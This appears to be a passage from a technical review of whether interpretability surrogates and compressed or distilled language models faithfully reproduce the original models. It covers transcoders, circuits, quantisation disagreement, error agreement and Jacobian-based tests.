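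The most informative test removes one step of the repair at a time. For GPT-2's transcoder on the misleading prompts, with r = 32 and a largest possible gap of 8, the results were:

| Version | Subspace gap | nComp |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Reducing the gap to zero made the causal score much worse, and the best version still had some gap. A gap of zero only means that the features span the right subspace. Two features that should point east and north could swap places without changing the gap, but every explanation that used them would then be wrong.

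The refit alone raised nComp but left most of the gap. It also cut the change in cross-entropy from 0.0473 to 0.0058, about 90% of the improvement from the refit and rotation together. The rotation lowered nComp by 0.30 on its own but raised it by 0.11 when added to the refit, so its contribution can't be given as a single number.

The reported results for GPT-2's autoencoders use the rotation alone, which improved every score. The rotation kept 512 of 768 directions instead of 32, so it discarded much less of the dictionary. How well it works therefore depends heavily on r, the number of directions kept, which the theory does not determine.

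Lim and colleagues also applied GAE where there was no shift, to held-out text from the original models' training collections. It raised nComp from 1.011 to 1.109 for GPT-2's transcoder and from 0.746 to 0.820 for Pythia's. They attribute this to small differences between the sample and the whole collection. The refit may also correct errors unrelated to a shift. The improvements on new text were about 2 to 11 times as large, so some property of the new text probably contributes to them.

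However, the same control raises doubts about how much harm the shift did. In five of the six cases, the unrepaired transcoder scored higher on the new text than on familiar text. Only GPT-2's score on the misleading prompts was lower. Scores on different texts are not strictly comparable, but the nComp scores are little evidence that the shift generally made these transcoders less faithful. The results are better evidence that GAE is a quick way to refit a dictionary than that the subspace gap explains why the dictionary needed refitting.

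### The dictionary or the encoder?

GAE never changes the encoder, so its success cannot show whether the encoder also fails on new inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined both the encoder and decoder of sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Each activation was a sum of a few feature vectors, chosen from more features than the activation had dimensions. During training, the first feature appeared only with features from one half of the list. During testing, it appeared only with features from the other half. This is like training on red squares and blue circles and testing on red circles.

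Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse combination of dictionary vectors for each input. They measured the average correlation between recovered and true feature activations, where 1 is perfect. With the autoencoder's dictionary, the score was usually between 0.15 and 0.4, whether the encoder or FISTA found the activations. With the true dictionary, FISTA was nearly perfect. With a dictionary learned by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates, it scored about 0.75 to 0.95 when there were not too many features. They conclude that the dictionary is the main obstacle.

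The autoencoders scored only 0.2 to 0.5 even on familiar combinations, so the new combinations did not create this problem. With 100 true features, the alternating method reached 0.98 on familiar combinations from 1,000 examples, while the autoencoders were still below 0.5 after 100,000, so a shortage of data does not explain it either. Both methods can represent the same dictionaries, which rules out the class limit on the dictionary. Either training fails to find the right dictionary, or a wrong dictionary fits better with a one-pass encoder.

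Top-K autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, were an exception when there were only 100 true features. Their dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored 0.87 on new combinations when it used that dictionary. But only about half of the features that their own encoder activated were right, so the encoder seems to have been the weaker part here. With 5,000 features, neither they nor the alternating method learned a good dictionary.

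If the dictionary is wrong, replacing the encoder cannot show that the original encoder was adequate, because even a perfect encoder would fail. A one-pass encoder trained to use the true dictionary would be a fairer test. In real language models the true features are unknown, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts, so they could only compare methods on ordinary text classification. Classifiers using features extracted from Gemma 2 2B activations were 95.8% accurate with the alternating method and 94.6% accurate with a Top-K autoencoder.

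### Reconstruction error as a warning

Even without a repair, it would help to know when an input is unfamiliar to the surrogate. Reconstruction error can provide a warning, since anyone who explains an activation already has the true value to compare with. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine it with a measure of unusual feature activity:

score = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

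Here x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, s is its median error on the training data, zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active in training. A feature active 1% of the time has weight log 99, or about 4.6, and one active half the time has weight zero.

One study trained a small GPT-2-style model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos to the input. With one typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active in the sixth layer. With typos in half the words, the average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7, or about 8%. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text, so a single passage with a few typos could easily go unnoticed.

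The score was useful for choosing training data. When Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on passages with typos, passages scoring in the top 30% led to a final loss over 3% lower than those in the bottom 10%. The score was also nearly uncorrelated with two established measures of unfamiliarity, so it provides different information.

A high score does not show whether the surrogate or the original is failing. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more autoencoder features became active. Some of those features may accurately reflect the original's failure. A low score does not guarantee that the surrogate is faithful, because squared error gives little weight to weak directions, which the bracket models show can matter on new inputs.

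### When the student writes its own text

A distilled language model can face unfamiliar inputs even when users' requests are exactly like those in training, because it may have learned from text the teacher wrote but has to continue text it wrote itself. After one unusual token, the student is in a context the teacher would rarely have produced, and it is more likely to choose another unusual token there. If each token had a 1% chance of leading the student into an unfamiliar context, about 87% of 200-token replies would reach one.

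On-policy distillation changes the fitting distribution to match. The student writes a reply, both models compute their next-token probabilities at every position in it, and training reduces:

loss = average over the student's replies of Σₜ KL(student‖teacher) at token t

The replies the student trains on change as the student changes. This method collects the contexts the student actually produces, whereas data augmentation widens the set of inputs in the hope of covering those that matter. One drawback is that the teacher's predictions may be less reliable when it has to continue text it might never have written.

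*OPRD* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) reports that several production systems now use on-policy distillation as a main stage of post-training. Computing the full KL divergence takes a lot of memory, because a model such as Qwen3 has about 151,000 possible tokens. Most systems therefore estimate it from the one token the student wrote, using log(student's probability / teacher's probability). This estimate is right on average but very noisy once the student and teacher are close.

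Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The KL divergence is 0.005, but an estimate from one sampled token has a standard deviation of 0.1, 20 times the divergence. If the student improves to 0.51 and 0.49, the divergence falls to 0.0002 and the standard deviation to 0.02, 100 times the divergence. Yang and colleagues blame this noise when students stop improving before they reach the teacher's level. If they are right, much of the gap that remains after the mismatch is removed is optimisation error.

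Their alternative, On-Policy Representation Distillation, trains the student to match the teacher's internal activations on the student's own replies, which avoids the noisy estimate. With a teacher and student of 1.5 billion parameters each, it scored 2.7 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, than the best method that matched only output probabilities. It was also 1.44 times as fast. On three sets of competition problems, it closed the gap to the teacher, while the output-based methods levelled off below the teacher's level.

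These scores do not measure how closely the student matches the teacher, and comparing on-policy methods with each other does not show how much students gain from training on their own text instead of the teacher's. The basic version requires both models to have the same architecture and compatible starting weights, so the student may have started close to the teacher. Starting close also helped in self-distillation.

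When two models differ in size, Yang and colleagues match their activations only within a small shared subspace. For Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, activations projected onto eight directions had a cosine similarity of 0.95, and using more directions lowered the similarity. A student trained this way can still differ from its teacher in all the other directions.

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch only for replies to the training prompts. If a student model is trained this way on mathematics problems, legal questions will still be unfamiliar inputs.

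## Does doing the task well show that a surrogate copies the original?

The students that trained on their own replies scored well on competition mathematics, but those scores do not measure how closely the students matched their teachers. Researchers judge many other surrogates by task scores, and often present a compressed language model as equivalent to the original because its accuracy has barely changed. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes "loss recovered" as a measure of a sparse autoencoder's faithfulness. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) defines part of a vision model as faithful if running only that part keeps task performance within a small tolerance of the whole model's.

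### What a task score can rule out

A large drop in a task score proves that the surrogate differs from the original. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the two models disagree on at least 10% of inputs. An unchanged score is much weaker evidence that they agree, unless both are nearly perfect. Two models can disagree only on inputs where at least one of them is wrong, so if each is right 99% of the time, they disagree on at most 2% of inputs. At 74% accuracy, they can disagree on up to 52%.

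Loss recovered can also rule out a good copy but not confirm one. A score near 0 rules it out, as does a negative score, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes is possible when a reconstruction does more damage than replacing the activations with zeros. A score of 1 shows only that the average loss is the same with the reconstruction as without it. Two models that predict text almost perfectly must agree with each other, but language models are far from that accurate, so two of them can have the same average loss and still make different predictions. *SAEBench* (2025) treats the trade-off between sparsity and such fidelity scores as necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder.

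### Equal accuracy, different answers

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compares two methods of rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ. Applied to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they gave accuracies of 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 school mathematics problems, averaged over five runs. The problems divide as follows:

| | AWQ right | AWQ wrong |
|---|---|---|
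| GPTQ right | 65.16% | 9.12% |
| GPTQ wrong | 8.54% | 17.18% |

One version alone is right on 9.12% of the problems and the other alone on 8.54%, so their accuracies differ by only 0.58 points. But they disagree on all of these problems, which make up 17.66% of the total. They may also give different wrong answers to the problems both get wrong, which could raise the disagreement to as much as 34.84%.

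Singh chose this comparison, the most extreme of eight, because it is easy to read. Published results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with a task show the same pattern. The median share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 pairings the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different items right.

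Compression corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the original's margins, the differences in probability between its first and second choices. On a multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more easily, and one method of 4-bit rounding changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones.

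Suppose a model starts with 60% accuracy and compression changes its answers at these rates. Right answers that become wrong lower its accuracy by 3 points. Another 5.3% of all answers were wrong and change. With four options, a third or slightly more of those become right, which raises accuracy by about 2 points. Overall, accuracy falls by about 1 point, although about 5% of all answers switch between right and wrong.

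### Why the original's mistakes are the better test

A surrogate that always gave the correct answer would agree with the original on every input the original gets right and disagree on every input it gets wrong. We can therefore distinguish a copy from a model that is merely good at the task by checking whether it makes the same mistakes as the original.

This test needs a baseline too, because many models tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one collection of benchmarks, two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects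 for this by using other models' choices to estimate how likely a model is to pick each wrong option. For distilled students, a control student with a different teacher provides the baseline.

### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

A circuit is a surrogate made from the original's own parts. Researchers keep some attention heads, or some of the connections between components, and replace the signals from everything else, for example with averages over many prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the original's errors. In one task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the right answer is Sara. It chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

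They split agreement in two:

correct agreement = share of the original's right answers that the circuit reproduces

error agreement = share of the original's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly

If the circuit gives a different wrong answer, that counts as a disagreement. The table compares both rates with a task score, which is the average margin in favour of the right name, scaled so that an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

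| Circuit | Size | Task score | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 264 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuit with the highest task score reproduced the fewest of GPT-2's errors. Its score of 1.486 means it favoured the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does, which is also a failure to copy the model. Overall agreement would hide the missed errors because GPT-2 makes so few. The hand-found circuit agrees with GPT-2 on about 98.8% of all prompts, but always choosing the right name would give 99.1% agreement.

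The three automatic methods (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning) minimised the KL divergence from GPT-2's full output rather than looking for right answers. But GPT-2 made an error on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts, so its errors had little influence. A low KL divergence also does not guarantee that a circuit gives the same answers as the original. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on four tasks, and in most of the tasks it counted the original's mistakes as answers to reproduce. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better KL score reproduced the answers less well.

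Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hand-found circuit fails to reproduce GPT-2's mistakes because they are close calls that any small change would reverse. They compared the mistakes with right answers that GPT-2 gave by similarly small margins. The circuit reproduced 94.9% of these right answers but only 14.8% of the mistakes, so close calls explain little of the difference. They explained much more on multiple-choice science questions. There, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its wrong ones, but only 46.7% of the right answers whose margins were similar to those of the wrong ones.

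Some circuits do reproduce the original model's mistakes. On a task of completing the documentation of Python functions, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the original's wrong answers and 65.6% of its right ones.

Choosing a model's parts by their task score can produce an ability that the original model lacks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) introduced a method for pruning a model to the few nodes a task needs. The post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* applied it to a nonsense task, in which "when leo went to the woods," should continue with "is", and the same sentence about a girl should continue with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. The original model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the circuit's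 accuracy must come from the selection of nodes.

### Attempts to restore the mistakes

Zhang and colleagues tried several repairs for the circuits in the name task:

| Change | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Give errors half the total weight in ACDC's search | 9.3% → 37.0% | 98.7% → 91.0% |
| Search with 500 errors and 500 right answers | 9.3% → 44.2% | 98.7% → 91.4% |
| Add 63 head-position rules to the hand-found circuit | 14.2% → 75.1% | 99.3% → 98.9% |

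Adding errors to the search data lowered overall agreement by about 7 points. GPT-2 is right on over 99% of ordinary prompts, so the 7.3-point loss on those far outweighs the gain on the errors. A shortage of errors is also not the whole explanation, because on a set of science questions where 38% of the search examples were already errors, the circuits still reproduced right answers better than wrong ones at most sizes.

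The 63 rules worked much better. Each rule restores one attention head's output at one kind of position, such as the last word of the prompt. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors and lost 106 right answers. Random extensions of similar structure reached 17% to 41% error agreement. Shifting the hand-found circuit's output towards the repeated name reached 20% error agreement at the same correct agreement, so the rules do more than make the circuit wrong more often.

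In terms of the basic identity, new search data addresses distribution mismatch, and extra heads relax the class limit. The comparison is confounded because the search for the rules also rewarded error agreement directly. The rules also more than triple the size of the circuit, which makes it harder to understand. On a further 5,200 prompts, the rules lowered correct agreement by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point limit Zhang and colleagues had set.

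The restored heads help explain some of the mistakes, because some of these heads carry information about the object that one person gives the other. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in the information for "snack", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The object doesn't affect the right answer, so someone looking only for the parts that solve the task could easily leave these heads out.

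### Close copies that predict badly

A surrogate can also track the original closely and still do the task badly. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fits linear surrogates to small neural networks that predict a number. Its linearity score is the surrogate's R² measured against the network's own outputs.

Eshbaugh compared each surrogate with a line fitted directly to the true answers. The last three columns here give R² against those answers:

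| Data | Linearity score | Network | Direct line | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The first dataset was a check that the score is low when no line can match the network closely. On the insurance data, the surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs worse than the direct line did. The surrogate missed 8% of the network's variation, which is enough to contain most of the network's 0.09 advantage over the direct line.

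It is not very surprising that the surrogate did worse than the direct line, because no line can have a lower squared error than the direct one on the data used to fit both. Only the size of the shortfall is informative, and here it is suspiciously large. If both lines are least-squares fits to the same data, the shortfall equals the part of the network's error that is a linear function of the inputs. That would be 0.11 out of a total error of 0.13, so adding a suitable line to the network would have removed most of its error. A well-trained network should not have so much error that is this easy to remove, so some of the shortfall may come from how the models were fitted or from differences between the training and test data.

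The third dataset, on Californian house prices, tests the same question under a shift in the inputs. Eshbaugh trained the models on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and tested them on all three income groups. The errors are root mean squared errors against the true prices:

| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
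| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about the same for middle and high incomes, but it predicted worse than the network for middle incomes and better for high incomes. It did better for high incomes because the network was much less accurate there, not because it copied the network more closely.

### Students of misguided teachers

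In distillation, a student can copy its teacher exactly and still do the task badly if the teacher is wrong. Suppose the truth is x + u, the teacher ignores u and outputs x, and the student copies the teacher exactly. The gap between student and teacher is zero, but the student's mean squared error against the truth is the average of u², which grows with the size of u.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* proves a version of this for small neural networks with one hidden layer. The true rule depends on a factor the teacher cannot represent, and one parameter sets that factor's strength. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so changing the parameter does not affect its training or the student–teacher error. But the student's error against the truth always rises with the parameter, and it rises faster when the true rule is more complex. In the most complex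 case, this error exceeded the student–teacher error by about 0.27, while the paper counts a student–teacher error of up to 0.15 as successful imitation.

Measuring both errors helps in choosing a repair. If the student–teacher error is small but the error against the truth is much larger, the paper recommends improving the teacher, since a larger student would barely help. If both errors are large and close together, it recommends a larger student or a better architecture. That recommendation assumes the student is too small. But Stanton and colleagues' self-distilled students also had a large student–teacher error, and their size was not the cause. The true rule is unknown in practice, but one can estimate the error against it from labelled test data.

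The paper sets aside students that match their teacher poorly but do the task well. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* suggests that such students are common among language models. It measured how often distilled students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gave the same final answers as their teacher. On six sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlation between this agreement and student performance ranged from −0.63 to −0.09 and was statistically significant on only two. On eight tests of common sense, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant.

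The negative correlations do not show that copying harms students. "Performance" here seems to mean the improvement from distillation, because the same measure falls as students get larger. Larger students start out better and have less to gain, however closely they match the teacher. If the measure were final accuracy, the correlations would tend to be positive, because higher student accuracy raises the minimum possible agreement with the teacher.

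The students also depended heavily on what the teacher provided. Adding strong random noise to the teacher's logits cut one student's mathematics score from 55.9% to 5.9%. Using a teacher that had not been fine-tuned on the relevant kind of task lowered student performance by up to 40%, which fits the analysis of misguided teachers.

### When the task is what matters

For many uses, task scores are the right measure. Someone who runs a student model on a phone cares about fidelity only as a stand-in for quality, which they can measure directly if they have enough labelled examples.

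*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) discusses copying a model by querying it, and distinguishes doing the task well from matching the original. Someone who wants a free substitute only needs the copy to match or exceed the original's accuracy, which is easier because the copy need not share the original's mistakes. Someone who wants to find inputs that fool the original may need a copy that makes the same mistakes.

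A similar argument applies to tools for interpreting models. According to *Beyond Redundancy*, a high loss-recovered score shows that an autoencoder has captured the features that matter most to the original's predictions. The remaining error may not matter to someone who can use those features to steer the model reliably. But the best evidence for that is how often steering succeeds, measured for example by the share of pictures in which a stop sign has the requested colour, rather than the loss on ordinary text.

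Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles the deployed task, but they note that people use language models for much else. In open-ended conversation, compressed models that had changed many answers did significantly worse than their originals, despite similar benchmark accuracy. Fidelity also matters when a surrogate replaces a model that people have already tested, because the test results apply to the surrogate only to the extent that it behaves like the original.

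Even someone who cares only about accuracy needs to know how often the models disagree. Singh calculates how many test items it takes to show that two accuracies differ by less than a chosen margin:

n = 6.18 × (share of items that only one model gets right) / margin²

The constant allows a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent. Singh chose it to give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true accuracies are equal, but the chance is only about 60%, because the measured difference can fall outside the margin on either side. Raising the chance to 80% requires a constant of about 8.56. For GPTQ and AWQ, with 17.66% of problems in dispute and a margin of 2 points, the test needed 2,730 problems with Singh's constant and about 3,780 with the larger one, but it had 1,000. In five of the eight comparisons, changing only the sample of text used to set the rounding reversed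 which method scored higher. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a margin stated in advance.

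## Can a surrogate match every output and still compute differently?

A surrogate could match every answer the original gives, including its mistakes, but reach them by different steps. That would defeat the purpose of a transcoder. Nobody knows the true steps in a large language model, so the clearest evidence comes from small networks that researchers built themselves.

### A lookup table in place of two steps

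*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a hand-made network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If b is true and a is false, f is 1. If they are equal, both neurons are 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise:

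i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The researchers fitted two kinds of surrogate to all 16 possible inputs: a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a pair of separate transcoders, one per layer. Both kinds reproduced the two layers' outputs perfectly. The separate transcoders also found the true circuit, since their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in the second layer, and eight first-layer features did all the computation. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the answer directly to i. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and set the matching intermediate values to zero.

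The CLT therefore gets e to h right and i right, but its i does not depend on e to h. Changing e to h shows the difference. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), i is 1. Suppose that, just before the second layer reads e to h, someone replaces their values with those from the input (1, 1, 1, −1), where a XOR b is false. In the original, i becomes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1), which is 0. In the CLT, i stays at 1 because the first-layer features have already written 1 to it and no second-layer feature responds to the change.

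Chris Olah of Anthropic thinks that matching every intermediate value limits how far an ordinary transcoder's computation can differ from the model's. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares transcoders to sorting algorithms, where two algorithms whose memory matches after every operation are probably the same. The limit is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to a later layer without passing through the layers in between.

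### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

The CLT's penalty for a feature with activation a is tanh(c‖w‖a), where w is the feature's output vectors concatenated. Concatenating N vectors of norm 1 gives a vector of norm √N, so the penalty grows slowly as a feature writes to more layers.

Suppose that c and a are both 1. Four features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1), or about 3.05. One feature that writes to all four layers has a penalty of tanh(2), or about 0.96. Its first output vector accounts for 0.76 of that, and the other three add only 0.20. The CLT needs active features in the first layer anyway to reproduce that layer's output, and having them also write the later layers' outputs adds little to the penalty.

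The penalty also doesn't depend on how many features the CLT has in total. For n XOR pairs joined by AND, a lookup table needs 2ⁿ features, one for each input that makes the output true, but only one is active at a time. The true circuit needs 2n + 1 neurons. With two pairs, the table needs 4 features and the circuit needs 5 neurons, but with ten pairs, the table needs 1,024 features and the circuit needs only 21 neurons. The toy network may exaggerate the problem, because language has far too many combinations for a complete lookup table.

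Some newer designs make the shortcut even easier to take. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) pools the features of all layers and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a fixed total for each token. A feature counts once toward that total no matter how many layers it writes to, and most of the kept features can come from early layers.

One possible remedy is to penalise the output vector for each layer separately, so that four vectors incur about four times the penalty of one. The write-up of the Boolean experiment proposes this but does not test it. A reader who tried a version of it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would still allow shorter skips.

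### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) skip steps in real models too, their active features should be concentrated in early layers. The researchers trained CLTs and separate transcoders for GPT-2 small, with similar settings and 100 million tokens of text. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

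They then traced the most likely next token through public transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on about 60 prompts. All layers contributed about equally when each had a separate transcoder, but with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

This evidence is indirect. When several layers reinforce the same concept, a CLT is supposed to represent it once, in the layer where it first appears, which shifts activity to early layers. In these counts, this legitimate merging looks the same as a skipped step. The two sets of Gemma transcoders also came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

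The MIT licence, a common software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". For Gemma 2 2B, the separate transcoders suggest that two groups of features produce "sell": one promotes forms of that word, and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs. The CLT has no counterpart to the verb-list features, and its graph suggests that the model simply memorised the licence.

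The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Adjusting them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. So the original model responds to these features, but this does not prove that it relies on them when it completes the real licence. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right here and the separate transcoders wrong.

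A better test would cut the connection between two layers, so that the later one no longer receives what the earlier one computed. The behaviour should stop if the later layer uses the earlier one's result, and persist if the layers only reinforce the same concept.

### Memorising what the original never memorised

Separate transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah's toy network returns the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

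yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When the inputs are random, a transcoder recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder acquired a feature that the original does not have, which contributes:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, this feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs p exactly. If only one of the three inputs is 1, the feature is inactive. The features for the three separate inputs shifted so that they were no longer active on p.

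The transcoder now handles p with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. This requires both the repetition and the penalty, and Olah found that their product determined whether the memorising feature appeared. Licence texts are repeated often on the web, so a transcoder might memorise one even if the original model computes its wording more generally.

### Comparing responses to small changes

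Comparing outputs on p cannot reveal the memorising feature, because the two models' outputs are identical there. But raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises only y₁ to 1.1 in the original, while in the surrogate it raises y₁, y₂ and y₃ to 1.1.

Jacobian agreement scores this comparison by taking the cosine similarity between the two layers' Jacobians, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers, and averaging it over inputs. For the three inputs that matter here, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the surrogate's has ones everywhere. Their similarity is 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58, although the outputs match perfectly.

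Olah added a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians to the transcoder's training. Computing a full Jacobian for every input would take too long, so the penalty compares the two layers' responses to a change in a random direction v:

average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

This removed the memorising feature, though the features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the results very preliminary and points out a loophole. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can be barely active, and so add little to a penalty proportional to activation, but still have a steep slope. Training could use such features to match the Jacobian without matching the mechanism. Penalties that come closer to counting active features, such as tanh, penalise these features more heavily.

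A perfect match may not be desirable. If the original spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain one strong response for the active concept and about nine weak ones caused by the shared neurons. Olah would not want a transcoder to reproduce the weak ones.

The choice of Jacobians to compare also matters. Near the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the Boolean network's answer is i = a − b + c − d − 3. A CLT acting as a lookup table can use that expression, inside a ReLU, as its feature for this combination. Both models then have the same slopes with respect to a, b, c and d. Their second-layer Jacobians still differ, because i rises by 1 for each unit of e in the original but does not rise with e in the CLT.

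### Many transcoder features are the original's neurons

Transcoders became popular partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. It defines a neuron feature as one whose input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

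Neuron features are usually a minority of a transcoder's features but are active much more often than the rest. These are the figures for four transcoders with 262,000 features each, two thirds of the way through the original:

| Original | Share of features | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

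At a similar depth in Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian agreement between the transcoder and the MLP was about 0.3. This is low, because even the best rescaling of the transcoder's Jacobian would account for only 0.3², or 9%, of the sum of the squared entries in the MLP's Jacobian. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers, keeping an equal number of the MLP's most active neurons did at least as well as the transcoder.

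Neuron features also tend to reappear when training starts from different random weights. In a TopK transcoder with 1 million features, only 22,000 had a close match in a second transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features. This pattern depends on the training method. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 that reappeared but only 13,000 neuron features, so most of the features that reappeared were not neuron features.

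The other features may still be useful. For 76% of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the transcoder feature that best detected the pair was most active on text containing it, compared with close to 0% for neurons. It is unclear whether the original model has a separate internal step for each pair or whether the transcoder created one because that made reconstruction easier. Jacobians also describe only the effects of very small changes, so a feature could score badly on them and still predict the effect of a large intervention.

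The causal evidence is stronger for some neuron features. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the features that matched a known set of arithmetic neurons cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

In two public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), features that resembled neurons less tended to send a larger share of their output to later layers (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). This is consistent with CLTs using long-range outputs to skip steps in the original model's computation. But a feature that correctly represents computation spread across several layers would not resemble a single neuron either, so the correlation doesn't establish that CLTs skip steps.

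### Layers whose parts are known

A neuron that responds to several concepts is an imperfect reference for judging a transcoder. *Sparse Transformer* provides a better reference, a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active on any token, and most of the neurons have a recognisable meaning. One test measured whether a written description predicts where a neuron is active, with guessing expected to score 0.5. This model's neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for those of an ordinary model with the same loss.

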